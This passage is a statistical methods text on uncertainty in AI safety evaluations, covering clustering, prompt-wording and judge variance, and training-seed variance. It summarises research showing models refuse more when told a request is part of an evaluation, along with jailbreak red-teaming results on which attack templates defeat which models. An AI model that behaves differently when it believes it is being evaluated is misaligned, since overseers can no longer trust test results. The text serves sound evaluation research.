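Scores can correlate within many groupings at once, such as topic, template, author or language, so an evaluator can't choose a grouping from correlation alone. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the choice should depend on the study's design. They recommend clustering if the researcher sampled whole clusters and left out others in the population of interest, or if the researcher or outside circumstances assigned the condition under study to whole clusters. A researcher who draws individuals at random from a population to estimate its average doesn't need to cluster by region, even if people in the same region are alike.

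The team should cluster by item if its claim is about similar items in general, because that population includes items it never wrote. If the claim is only about these 200 items, the team has already tested every item in the population, so it should base the standard error on the spread of answers within items. The pooled figure of 1.26 points is wrong for both claims.

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) used a simulation in the first version of the paper to show that clustering without a reason can make confidence intervals too wide. They created a population of 10 million units in 100 clusters, with a treatment that raised the outcome in half of the clusters and lowered it by the same amount in the other half. They assigned the treatment to units at random and sampled 1% of units, which covered all 100 clusters. Over 10,000 such samples, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true average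 effect 95% of the time. Clustered intervals were several times wider and contained it every time. If the 100 clusters had been a random draw from 1,000, the clustered intervals would have been correct, but the sample would have looked the same, so the researcher has to know how the data arose to choose between the two methods.

The table applies this reasoning to common designs in safety evaluation.

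| How the scores arose | Claim | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Separately written requests, several answers each | Similar requests | Item |
| Templates filled in with different targets | Similar templates | Source template |
| Prompts built with ten jailbreak methods | Jailbreak methods in general | Attack family |
| Prompts built with ten jailbreak methods | These ten methods only | Item |
| Logs of real conversations | Similar users | User |

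The third and fourth rows use the same data. A developer who wants to claim that a model resists jailbreaks in general needs the wider interval, because an attacker may invent an eleventh method. The developer has only ten clusters from which to calculate that interval. Sometimes the data lack the ideal clustering variable. One of Kireyev's two sources had no user identifiers, so he clustered its conversations by groups of nearly identical prompts.

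The rule about assignment matters when an evaluator compares kinds of model. Weidener and colleagues found that the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's four models as for the other 14. The 95% interval for this ratio ran from 14.6 to 30.3 with clustering by prompt, and from 5.7 to 77.6 with clustering by model. All answers from one model share a developer, and Weidener and colleagues accept the wider interval as the right one. Even that interval may be too narrow, since it rests on 18 models, and three of Anthropic's four are successive versions of Claude Opus.

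### Nested and crossed clusters

Clusters are often nested, with answers inside items, items inside templates and templates inside attack families. The clustered formula allows any pattern of correlation within a cluster. An evaluator can therefore cluster once, at the outermost level they would resample if they repeated the study, and this accounts for correlation at every level inside it.

Suppose the team had made its 200 requests by filling in 40 templates with five targets each, and a third of the between-item variance (0.03 of 0.09) lay between templates. The variance of the score would be 0.03/40 + 0.06/200 + 0.0687/1,000, which gives a standard error of 3.3 points. The standard error clustered by item would still be about 2.3 points. RefusalBench has a similar structure, with 141 prompts in 47 triples. The three prompts in a triple set the same task for targets of different biological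 risk. Repeating the evaluation with new tasks would mean drawing new triples, so for a claim about similar tasks it is better to cluster by triple than by prompt.

Economists have tended to recommend the largest clusters available. Abadie and colleagues quote a 2015 survey in which Cameron and Miller advise researchers to use bigger clusters until there are too few of them, and object that this can make intervals needlessly wide. In a safety evaluation, such an interval can keep the team from detecting a real rise in harmful compliance. *Testing for the appropriate level of clustering in linear regression models* (2023) offers a formal test for choosing a level, but no test on the sample can show whether the claim extends to templates the team never sampled.

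Some clusters cross instead of nesting. In RefusalBench, every model answers every prompt, so two answers can be related through the prompt or the model. Two-way clustering adds the variance calculated with answers clustered by prompt to the variance with answers clustered by model. It then subtracts the variance with answers clustered by prompt-model combination, which the first two terms count twice.

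### When there are few clusters

The reliability of a clustered standard error depends on the number of clusters, G, regardless of how many scores each cluster contains. With few clusters, the estimated variance is too small on average, because the scores lie closer to their own mean than to the true mean. The estimate is also imprecise, so an interval of ±1.96 standard errors misses the true value too often.

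The bias and the imprecision both have simple corrections. For equal clusters, multiplying the variance by G/(G − 1) removes the bias. Replacing 1.96 with the corresponding value from the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom accounts for the imprecision, because that distribution has heavier tails than the normal. The last column of the table shows how often an uncorrected 95% interval would contain the true value if clusters were equal in size and their averages were normally distributed.

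| Clusters | Multiplier from the t distribution | Increase in standard error from G/(G − 1) | Coverage without either correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.97 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 20 | 2.09 | 2.6% | 93% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 5.4% | 90% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 11.8% | 85% |

Coverage can be much worse when a few clusters are far larger than the rest or when harmful answers are rare, because the estimate then depends on a handful of clusters. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) is a practical guide, and *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023), by the same researchers, describes faster versions of two further remedies. The jackknife leaves out one cluster at a time, recalculates the score and estimates the variance from the spread of the results. It also shows whether the score depends heavily on a single cluster.

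The wild cluster bootstrap tests a hypothesis by simulation. Suppose the team wants to know whether its score is compatible with a true rate of 15%. It subtracts 0.15 from every label, then tosses a coin for each cluster and reverses the sign of all the differences in that cluster if the coin lands tails. It adds 0.15 back and calculates how many standard errors the new mean lies from 15%. After thousands of repetitions, the p-value is the share of simulated results at least as extreme as the real one. Reversing whole clusters preserves the correlation within them. The method can't make up for having very few clusters. Five clusters allow only 32 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 6.25%. Replacing the coin toss with a random multiplier that can take more than two values gives finer-grained p-values but adds no information.

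*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) tested whether models behave differently when a prompt describes the request as part of a safety evaluation, as a live user's message or neutrally. Each of 20 items appeared in two wordings and three framings, with seven answers to each combination, for 840 answers per model. The items were the clusters, and 20 is few for clustered standard errors, so the main analysis reduced the answers to one difference per item and applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether positive or negative ones dominate. For the instruction-tuned OLMo 3 7B model, the evaluation framing raised refusals by 11.8 points over the neutral one (p = 0.007). Refusals rose on 12 items and did not change on five.

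In a secondary analysis, Burnat and Davidson tested whether the evaluation framing affects the instruction-tuned model differently from its base model. Clustered standard errors gave p-values of 0.050 for refusals and 0.025 for harmful compliance. A bootstrap that resamples whole items raised these to 0.062 and 0.18. They attribute the second increase to a known problem with standard errors for rare events, and note that the effect kept its sign in 99.5% of the resamples. But 29 of the instruction-tuned model's 48 harmful answers came from one item, so the study had far fewer than 20 useful clusters for this outcome, and 0.18 is a better guide than 0.025.

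### Factors with only one level

Clustered standard errors don't capture variation from a factor that takes only one level in the data. Suppose the team's single wording raises compliance by two points on every request. Each item's average and the overall mean both rise by two points, so the deviations between them don't change and the clustered standard error stays at 2.28 points. The same is true of a judge that is too strict on every answer or a training seed that happens to produce a more compliant model.

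Adding a second level makes the variation visible, but the estimate of it is very imprecise. If the team trained a second model from another seed and clustered by model, it would have two clusters and therefore one degree of freedom. The multiplier for a 95% interval would then be 12.7 instead of 1.96.

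## Prompt variants and judges

If a team uses the same prompt wording or judge throughout, that choice shifts every label in the same way. The team can reduce the resulting error by adding wordings and judges, but not by adding items.

### The crossed formula

If the team draws V wordings independently, their effects partly cancel, and the variance of their average effect is the wording component divided by V. Similarly, averaging over M independently drawn judges divides the judge component by M.

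In a fully crossed design, each item appears in every wording, every judge labels every combination, and the researcher repeats each call K times. The variance of the score is then the sum of these terms:

| Term | What the component measures |
|---|---|
| item / N | Some items get harmful labels more often than others |
| wording / V | A wording raises or lowers the rate on all items |
| judge / M | A judge is stricter or more lenient on all items |
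| item × wording / (N × V) | A wording raises the rate on some items and lowers it on others |
| item × judge / (N × M) | Judges disagree about particular items |
| wording × judge / (V × M) | A wording makes one judge stricter but not another |
| remainder / (N × V × M) | Effects peculiar to one combination of item, wording and judge |
| repeats / (N × V × M × K) | Identical calls give different labels |

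Adding items shrinks every variance term that is divided by N, the number of items, but not the wording, judge and wording-by-judge terms. Those three terms therefore set a minimum standard error that adding items can't reduce.

Messing adapted this formula from generalizability theory, a branch of psychological testing that studies how much a person's score depends on the choice of questions and raters. He calls the sum "total evaluation error". His version has extra terms for temperature, but at a single temperature these terms merge with those for item and wording.

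The team has one judge and makes no claim about others, so the judge terms drop out. With one trained model, the item and item-by-seed components act as a single component of 0.07. The variance is therefore 0.07/200 + 0.0004/1 + 0.02/200 + 0.0687/1,000, or 0.00092, and the standard error is 3.03 points. Without the wording's main effect (the 0.0004 term), the standard error is 2.28 points, which is what the team calculated from its item averages.

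The next table varies the number of items, still with a single wording and five answers per item. Assuming normally distributed errors, the last column is the chance that a 95% interval based on the item averages contains this model's true rate across similar items and wordings.

| Items | Standard error from item averages (points) | Standard error counting the wording (points) | Coverage of the simple interval |
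|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.28 | 3.03 | 86% |
| 2,000 | 0.72 | 2.13 | 49% |
| 20,000 | 0.23 | 2.01 | 18% |

Messing found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. He had three language models judge 4,676 of these matches under five versions of the instructions. As the number of matches grew, the coverage of simple 95% intervals fell to 78%, while the coverage of intervals that accounted for variation across judges and instructions stayed at 95%.

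### Request wording and judge instructions

An evaluation with an automatic judge uses two prompts, one with the request for the tested model and one with instructions for the judge on how to label the answer. The prompt variants in the running example are different wordings of the request, so they can change what the tested model writes. Changing the judge's instructions changes only the labels.

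The formula applies to both request wordings and judge instructions, but a variance component estimated for one can't be used to estimate the other. Messing's safety analysis varied the judge's instructions and kept the tested models' answers fixed, so it can't show whether 0.0004 is realistic for the team's request wordings. A team that varies both needs a separate count and component for each, along with their interactions. Messing analyses one stage at a time and acknowledges that this leaves out interactions between the tested model and the judge, such as a judge's leniency towards one model's style.

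Messing counts each AI agent harness as another prompt variant. A harness is the software that supplies the model's system prompt and tools and runs its loop of actions. A score from a single harness therefore has the same hidden variance as a score from a single request wording. This matters for tests such as Terminal-Bench, which sets agents tasks at a computer's command line and lists some models with several harnesses.

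### Disagreement between judges

Messing's safety data come from AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. He gave 36 of its prompts to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast. He dropped three refusals and used the remaining 141 answers as his items. Three judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, rated 94.2% of the answers safe on average, with a 95% interval of ±3.7 points.

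The table shows the main contributions to the variance of that average. The last column converts each contribution into the standard deviation of the underlying effect by multiplying it by the number of levels and taking the square root.

| Source | Share of the variance of the average | Levels in the design | Standard deviation of the effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% | 3 | 2.2 |
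| Item, within hazard category | 20.8% | 141 | 10.2 |
| Item by judge | 16.7% | 423 | 15.8 |
| Instructions by judge | 12.4% | 15 | 2.6 |
| Instructions | under 0.5% | 5 | under 0.3 |

The three judge-related terms add up to 73%. When Messing left out each judge in turn, their combined share stayed between 68% and 83%, so no single judge explains the result. The judges differ in average strictness by only a couple of points, and this difference makes up 0.8% of the variance of a single label. It dominates the variance of the average because the design has 141 items but only three judges.

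The judge and item-by-judge terms require different remedies. If one judge is consistently stricter, the evaluator can recalibrate or replace it. A large item-by-judge term means that the judges disagree about particular answers, which the evaluator should read. In this test, most answers were plainly safe, and the disagreement was concentrated in the 6% that were borderline.

The judges' 73% share of the total is probably too high for a claim about similar requests. The 141 items are answers to only 36 prompts, and four models' answers to the same prompt are likely to resemble each other. Messing's model groups items by hazard category but has no term for the shared prompt. Clustering by prompt would probably raise the items' contribution and lower the judges' share.

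A variance decomposition also can't identify which judge is right. Three judges that make the same errors would agree, so the judge component would be small. Chatbot Arena provides an outside check because people voted on the same matches. When the judges rated each answer on a scale, a single judge agreed with the human vote on 67.0% of matches, and an average over judges and instructions agreed on 74.9%. When the judges picked the better answer instead, averaging raised agreement from 68.3% to 71.9%. Averaging made the labels more accurate as well as more stable, at least where human preference is the standard.

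### Twelve sets of instructions for one judge

The instructions had almost no overall effect in Messing's safety data but a very large effect in another experiment. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had six models each answer 400 HarmBench requests once, at temperature 0. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the six models, then judged every answer under 12 sets of instructions.

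All 12 sets defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. Half told the judge to break the answer into separate claims and assess each one, and half asked for a single overall verdict. Half gave the judge the persona of a safety expert, and half used neutral language. Zhang wrote three versions of each of the four combinations.

| Tested model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Range (points) | Largest range from rewording alone (points) |
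|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 24.2 | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 18.6 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 17.1 | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 13.8 | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The last column compares only versions with the same structure and the same kind of persona. The judge found 20.3% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful when the judge's system prompt read "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation", and 37.5% when it read "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric".

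Incidental rewording of the prompt affected the harmful rate more than the deliberate changes did. Averaged over the six models, asking for an overall verdict instead of a claim-by-claim assessment raised the rate from 10.7% to 13.6%, and dropping the persona raised it from 11.4% to 12.9%. The largest range from rewording alone averaged 10.8 percentage points.

DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under all 12 sets of instructions, but the order of models with closer rates depended on the set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a lower harmful rate than GLM-5 under one set (5.8% against 7.9%) and a higher rate under another (16.8% against 15.0%).

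Most of the variation came from the 100 requests about copyrighted material, where the harmful rate differed by 39.6 points between the strictest and the most lenient instructions. In every other category the range was 5.4 points or less, and those categories combined could have moved the overall rate by no more than 2.7 points. Zhang suggests that people can reasonably disagree about whether some responses are harmful, such as a paraphrase of a copyrighted text. The shared definition may also have contributed, because "actionable information" fits instructions for making a weapon much better than it fits song lyrics.

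### Reconciling the two experiments

Messing's figure of under 0.5% covers only the effect the instructions have on all three judges alike. Instructions that make one judge stricter and another more lenient add to the instructions-by-judge term, which is 12.4%. Zhang's main experiment has one judge, so the two effects can't be separated and both appear in full in its results. In Messing's data, changing the instructions produced shifts in a single judge's average rate with a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, but these shifts almost cancelled across the three judges.

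Zhang and Messing also use different statistics. Zhang reports the gap between the highest and lowest of 12 rates for each tested model, while Messing reports a share of variance for answers pooled from four models. The standard deviation of DeepSeek V3's 12 rates is 8.8 points. Pooling Zhang's six models lowers the standard deviation to 4.3 points, much closer to Messing's 2.6. HarmBench's heavy weighting toward copyright requests could explain the remaining difference.

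An evaluator with a single judge should therefore plan for the single-judge figure, or a larger one if the test contains many borderline answers. The instructions may hardly matter when few answers are borderline. GPT-4.1's 12 rates, for example, had a standard deviation of only 0.7 points.

Zhang's supplementary experiment shows why judges and instructions should be crossed. It used three judges but gave each one different instructions. GLM-5, which used the third version of every combination, found 14.2% of answers harmful on average, against 7.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 8.6% for MiniMax M2. The instructions alone could explain the whole difference between the judges, because in the main experiment, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 used all 12 sets, the third versions averaged 17.0% and the others 9.7%. Zhang acknowledges that the supplementary design can't separate the effect of the judge from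 the effect of the instructions. Having every judge use every set of instructions would have separated them.

### Fixed and random judges

The judge is fixed if the team reports only how often one named judge, following published instructions, labels answers harmful. A repeat of the evaluation would use the same judge, so the judge's strictness adds nothing to the standard error. That rate is enough for tracking successive versions of a model with the same judge. It doesn't support a comparison with another laboratory's score from a different judge, or a statement that 20% of answers are harmful by a broader standard than this judge's labels.

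If the claim is about what similar judges would conclude, the judge is random and the standard error must include the judge terms. The running example has no judge components, but Messing's estimates give a rough idea of their size. Adding his judge, item-by-judge and instructions-by-judge components to the team's variance would raise the standard error from 3.03 points to 4.7. Using three judges instead of one would lower it to 3.7.

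An evaluation can also use a fixed panel of several judges, as AILuminate's own scoring does with its evaluator models. The average then describes that panel, and differences in the judges' overall strictness again add no variance. Removing the judge's main effect from Messing's formula would narrow his interval for the AILuminate safe rate from ±3.7 points to about ±2.8.

Messing's treatment lies between the two. He describes judges as fixed, because researchers choose them on purpose, but he keeps a judge term in the interval to show how much the score depends on that choice. His simulations confirm that such intervals are too wide for a fixed panel, with coverage of 99% to 100%, but they are probably too narrow for judges in general. He calculates the judge component as the average squared distance of the three judges from their own mean, which on average underestimates the variance in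 a wider population of judges by a third. He also uses the multiplier 1.96, although three judges leave two degrees of freedom, for which the t distribution gives 4.30. A multiplier of 4.30 would be right if the judge term were the only source of error, and the correct value here is between 1.96 and 4.30.

Three well-known commercial models are not a random sample of judges. A practical compromise is to report the panel average, with an interval that applies only to that panel, and list each judge's rate beside it. Readers can then see how much the results depend on the judge without relying on a variance estimated from three values.

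A benchmark with one judge and one set of instructions is also easier to exploit. Messing cites a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, which found that Meta had tested 27 private model variants on Chatbot Arena before a launch and published only the best result. He simulated how many rating points a developer would gain by luck alone from picking the best of 27 submissions. The gain was 45 points with human voters, 56 with one automatic judge and one set of instructions, and 32 with three judges and five sets of instructions.

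### Equivalent wordings

Variation between wordings counts as measurement error only if all the wordings measure the same thing. Messing requires variants to keep the task, the inserted test content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the method of scoring the same. He allows differences in word choice, sentence structure and, to some extent, emphasis. For example, a judge may be told to assess whether an answer violates guidelines in one version and whether it could cause harm in another. Such variants can differ more than strict paraphrases, so they will usually produce a larger wording component.

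One of Messing's prompt variants for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, led to truncated answers. If a model's text is cut off before it states its choice, it gets no credit, even if it was about to answer correctly. Such a variant measures the effect of the length limit as well as knowledge, so a lower score under it wouldn't be evidence that the model is sensitive to phrasing.

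A single faulty variant can distort a decomposition. Across the four wordings in Messing's main MMLU analysis, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%, and the terms involving wording made up 2.7% of the variance of the average. An appendix reports another decomposition of 200 MMLU questions in which the wording and its interaction with the tested model make up 28.5%. The paper's conclusion about wording therefore depends on which variants are included. Before estimating any variance component, an evaluator should read some answers from each variant and check what share are empty, cut off or impossible to parse.

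Evaluators should also check that rewordings of a harmful request don't add a professional excuse or a fictional setting, which would give the model a new reason to comply and so change the request itself. Telling the model that it is being evaluated also changes the request, and Burnat and Davidson found that it can increase refusals. Evaluators who want to study such changes should treat them as separate conditions and report a rate for each. Averaging them would hide the differences between conditions and inflate the wording component of the variance.

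### Wordings are rarely a random sample

Dividing the wording component by V assumes that the wordings are independent draws from a population. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) defines this population as all changes to a prompt that preserve its meaning, and treats them as equally likely. Researchers can come close to sampling this way for mechanical features, such as the order of answer choices or the spacing between them. But nobody can list all paraphrases of an instruction, and users don't choose among them with equal probability.

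Zhang wrote 12 sets of instructions, and Messing wrote small sets of templates for most of his tests. For one test he asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to paraphrase a starting instruction. Wordings from one source tend to share habits of phrasing, so the variance between them may understate the variance between wordings from many sources.

Prompt variants can also be less independent than their number suggests. Zhang's third versions gave higher average rates than the first and second versions in all four combinations of structure and persona. They also shared some phrasing, as both third versions with a persona described the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist". If such shared features drive the results, 12 sets carry less information about wordings in general than 12 independent sets would.

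The objection weakens the claim that the interval can support, but it doesn't justify ignoring the variance between wordings. An evaluator who uses only one wording implicitly assumes that this variance is zero, which is the least plausible value. If the evaluator uses several, the interval supports a claim about wordings that the same process would produce, just as "similar items" usually means items that the same people would have collected. A report should state how the researchers produced the variants, include the benchmark's original wording if there is one, and give the score for each wording.

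For safety, the average over ordinary wordings may also be the wrong estimand, because an attacker can try many wordings and keep the one that works. A low average with a small standard error offers little reassurance if one natural phrasing gets the model to comply with half the requests.

### How many variants to use

Each wording the team adds helps less than the one before, much as with repeated answers. The table shows the team's 200 requests in different numbers of wordings, with one answer to each combination of request and wording. The claim applies to this trained model on similar items and wordings.

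| Wordings (V) | Total answers | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 3.45 |
| 2 | 400 | 2.78 |
| 3 | 600 | 2.51 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 2.28 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 2.08 |
| Unlimited | | 1.87 |

Asking each item in five wordings, with one answer per wording, uses the same 1,000 answers as the team's original plan of one wording with five answers, but cuts the standard error from 3.03 points to 2.28. Each added wording also adds an answer, so it averages out sampling noise as well as wording effects. Beyond ten wordings, most of the remaining error comes from variation between items.

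Lior and colleagues offer a procedure for choosing the number of prompt variants from data. The evaluator sets a margin of error and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, for which they suggest one percentage point and 10%. The evaluator then runs an inexpensive reference model on many variants, for example 100, and treats the average over all of them as the truth. Next, the evaluator draws smaller subsets and finds the smallest size at which the subset averages exceed the margin no more often than the acceptable chance. The evaluator uses that number of variants for every other model.

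They applied the procedure to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on MMLU, GPQA-Diamond and SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The number of prompt variants needed depended on both the test and the model, so no single number is safe to reuse. The models' score distributions often overlapped so much that the choice of prompt could have changed which model scored higher. Llama 3.1 8B needed more variants than Llama 3.3 70B, so evaluators may be able to use a small model to get a conservative estimate of how many variants a larger model from the same family needs.

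The number of wordings needed varies so much because it grows with the square of the standard deviation between wordings. If wording effects are roughly normal, the average of V wordings lies within one point of the true average 90% of the time when V is at least (1.645 × standard deviation in points)². The running example's standard deviation of 2 points requires 11 wordings. For Zhang's judge instructions, the formula gives 2 sets for GPT-4.1 and about 210 for DeepSeek V3. When the required number is in the hundreds, clarifying the definition of harm or separating out the disputed category will help more than adding sets of instructions.

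The *ReliableEval* procedure is limited in such cases because it can never recommend more than 100 variants. It draws its subsets from the same 100 variants that define the truth, so the error necessarily falls to zero as the subset approaches 100. It also requires the estimated variance between prompts to be accurate to within 0.01. This is a very loose requirement for scores between 0 and 1, because a standard deviation of 10 points corresponds to a variance of exactly 0.01. An estimate of zero would pass for any model with a smaller standard deviation between prompts.

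An earlier method, PromptEval (Polo and colleagues, 2024), reduces the number of runs needed to test many variants by running each one on only some of the items and predicting the missing scores with a statistical model. Lior and colleagues object that it assumes 0-or-1 scores, which limits its use for generated text. The team's harmful-or-harmless labels meet that assumption, so the objection doesn't rule out PromptEval for their evaluation. However, the predictions depend on how well the model fits, and an evaluator can easily miss a wording that fails on a few unusual requests if it was never run on them.

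## Training seeds and checkpoints

The training seed is fixed when a claim is about one released model. If that model's seed happened to make it unusually compliant with harmful requests, users will encounter the extra compliance, so it is part of the true rate and the developer doesn't need to train a second model. The seed is random when a claim is about a training recipe. A team that says its fine-tuning method lowers harmful compliance is making a claim about models nobody has trained yet, including those other teams will make by copying the method, so testing one trained model gives a sample size of one.

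In the running example, if the claim is about the training recipe and not just the trained model, the seed component of 0.0009 is added to the variance of 0.00092. This raises the standard error from 3.03 points to 4.26, and about half of the variance now comes from using only one seed.

Suppose the team trains S models from S seeds and tests them all on the same N items in the same wording, with K answers to each item. The variance of the average score is then

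Var(score) = seed/S + item × seed/(N × S) + answers/(N × S × K) + item/N + item × wording/N + wording

Only training more models can shrink the seed/S term. The trained model is therefore the unit of replication for a claim about a recipe, so 1,000 answers from each of two models count as two observations of the recipe, not 2,000. The table shows the example with 200 items, one wording and five answers per item from each model.

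| Trained models (S) | Standard error for the recipe (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.26 |
| 2 | 3.62 |
| 3 | 3.38 |
| 5 | 3.17 |
| 10 | 3.00 |
| Unlimited | 2.83 |

Most of this gain comes from training more models rather than collecting more answers. If the team spread its original 1,000 answers over five models, with each model answering each item once, the standard error would be 3.25 points. The team would, however, have to pay for four more training runs.

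With several models, the team can estimate part of the standard error directly by calculating one average per model and dividing the standard deviation of the S averages by √S. This estimate includes variation from the training seed and from randomness in the answers, but not from the choice of items and wording, which were the same for all the models. For a claim about similar items, the team must square the estimate, add the variance that the models share (0.08/200 in the example), and take the square root.

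### Seeds within pretraining runs within recipes

Developers usually train a language model in stages. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, and fine-tuning then teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Both stages involve chance, and the design is nested: each fine-tuning seed belongs to one pretraining run, and each pretraining run belongs to one recipe. A model's score is the sum of five parts:

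score = overall mean + recipe + pretraining run + fine-tuning seed + evaluation noise

If a researcher pretrains B base models from one recipe and fine-tunes each with F seeds, the training variance of the recipe's average score is

run variance/B + fine-tuning variance/(B × F)

Fine-tuning one base model many times reduces only the second term. The team in the running example fine-tunes a single base model, so S is the number of fine-tuning seeds and the team's claim applies only to that base model. To claim that its method works on base models in general, even just those pretrained on identical data, the team would need to fine-tune more than one base model.

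Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured all three levels. They started from a public collection of base models with 1 billion parameters, which has three pretraining runs for each of 25 pretraining data recipes. They gave every base model the same safety fine-tuning with two seeds, producing 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts (harmful requests worded to get past a model's safeguards) 20 times, and an automatic judge labeled each answer as a refusal or not.

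The recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in the models' mean non-refusal rates, the pretraining run for 32% and the fine-tuning seed for 19%. The 95% intervals are wide (12% to 70%, 16% to 59% and 11% to 37%, respectively) because the study has only 25 recipes to resample. These shares also change with the judge and the prompts. The first row below corrects for the judge's errors, and the others use raw labels.

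| Judge and prompts | Recipe | Pretraining run | Fine-tuning seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, jailbreak prompts (corrected) | 49% | 32% | 19% |
| Qwen3Guard, jailbreak prompts | 23% | 49% | 28% |
| WildGuard, plain harmful requests | 62% | 29% | 9% |
| WildGuard, harmless requests | 12% | 72% | 16% |

Chang and colleagues name a largest source of variance only for the harmless requests. The recipe's share also depends on how much the chosen recipes differ, so 25 near-identical recipes would have produced a much smaller share. For planning, the standard deviations are more useful than the percentages. On the jailbreak prompts, they were 2.7 points between pretraining runs and 2.1 points between fine-tuning seeds. Random variation in the answers added only 0.15 points because each model gave about 64,000 answers.

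These figures give the following standard errors for a recipe's mean non-refusal rate on this set of prompts.

| Pretraining runs | 1 fine-tuning seed each | 2 seeds each | 4 seeds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.44 | 3.11 | 2.93 |
| 2 | 2.43 | 2.20 | 2.07 |
| 3 | 1.99 | 1.79 | 1.69 |

Two pretraining runs with one seed each give a smaller standard error than one run with four seeds, even though they produce half as many final models. A standard error of 1 point would take 12 runs with one seed each. The recipes' averages varied with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, about the same as the error from testing one model per recipe. As a result, when Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model of each, the ranking was the opposite of the one from six-model averages 23% of the time.

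All these points were measured using a judge that often mislabeled refusals as non-refusals. The mean non-refusal rate was 52.8% according to the judge, and a human audit lowered it to 27.8%. If the judge's errors were equally common for every model, correcting them would also shrink the standard errors by about half.

### Which prompts fail

Two models can have the same average rate but fail on different prompts. Chang and colleagues correlated the non-refusal rates of pairs of models across the jailbreak prompts, after correcting for chance variation in the answers. The average correlation was 0.984 for models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in the fine-tuning seed, 0.811 for models from different pretraining runs of one recipe, and 0.779 for models from different recipes. The drop from a new pretraining run was over five times the further drop from a new recipe, and the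 three averages came in this order in all 25 recipes.

In the variance model, this pattern is part of the interaction between item and seed. The running example's components imply a correlation of 0.08/0.09, or 0.89, between two models tested in the same wording. The correlation of 0.984 between fine-tuning seeds on one base model suggests a much smaller interaction. The difference hardly affects the standard error of an average rate, because the formula divides the interaction by the number of items as well as the number of seeds. Removing the interaction would lower the example's standard error from 4.26 points to 4.21.

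The interaction matters far more to a red team, a group that searches for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Of the prompts that succeeded at least 90% of the time against one model, 75% did so against another model from the same pretraining run, and 61% did so against a model from a different run of the same recipe. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run and 27% of pairs that did not. A developer who pretrains a model again from the same data therefore can't rely on the list of weaknesses found in the earlier model.

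The seed number itself explains very little of this. Chang and colleagues pretrained one base model twice more from its original seed, with the same code, data order and initial weights. The weights began to differ at the first training step, probably because graphics processors add numbers in an order that varies between runs. By the end, the reruns were about 94% as far from the original model as a run from a different seed was. After fine-tuning, models from these same-seed runs had an average correlation of 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds of that recipe than to the 0.985 for models from a shared run. Recording the seed is therefore not enough to recreate a model, and fixing it doesn't remove "seed variance", which is variance between training runs.

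The pretraining run dominates only when the safety fine-tuning stays the same. Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data for one recipe and found a correlation of just 0.558 between models with the same base model but different safety data. The gap between shared and separate runs appeared at 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters, but nobody has repeated the experiment at the size of a commercial model.

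### Fine-tuning seeds and harmfulness

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied models that become less safe after fine-tuning on harmless data. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on each of two general instruction datasets. They ran every combination of model and dataset with five seeds, saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, and tested each checkpoint on 440 harmful requests.

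The share of requests fulfilled varied most across the five seeds for Llama after four passes through the Dolly dataset, ranging from 73% to 82%. These answers used a temperature of 0.7, so the range reflects both seed effects and chance in the answers. Five draws from a normal distribution span 2.33 standard deviations on average, so a range of 9 points suggests a standard deviation of roughly 3.9 points. With one answer to each of 440 requests and a rate near 77%, evaluation noise can contribute a standard deviation of at most 2.0 points. Subtracting the variances and taking the square root leaves at least 3.3 points for the seed. But this is the most extreme of 20 cases at that temperature, so the typical figure must be lower. The running example's 3 points is towards the top of the plausible range for such models.

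Fine-tuning on these datasets raised harmfulness above the base model's level in every case, regardless of seed. The effect of temperature was less clear. The Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges overlapped so much that, as Fraser and colleagues point out, a researcher using a single seed might have concluded the opposite.

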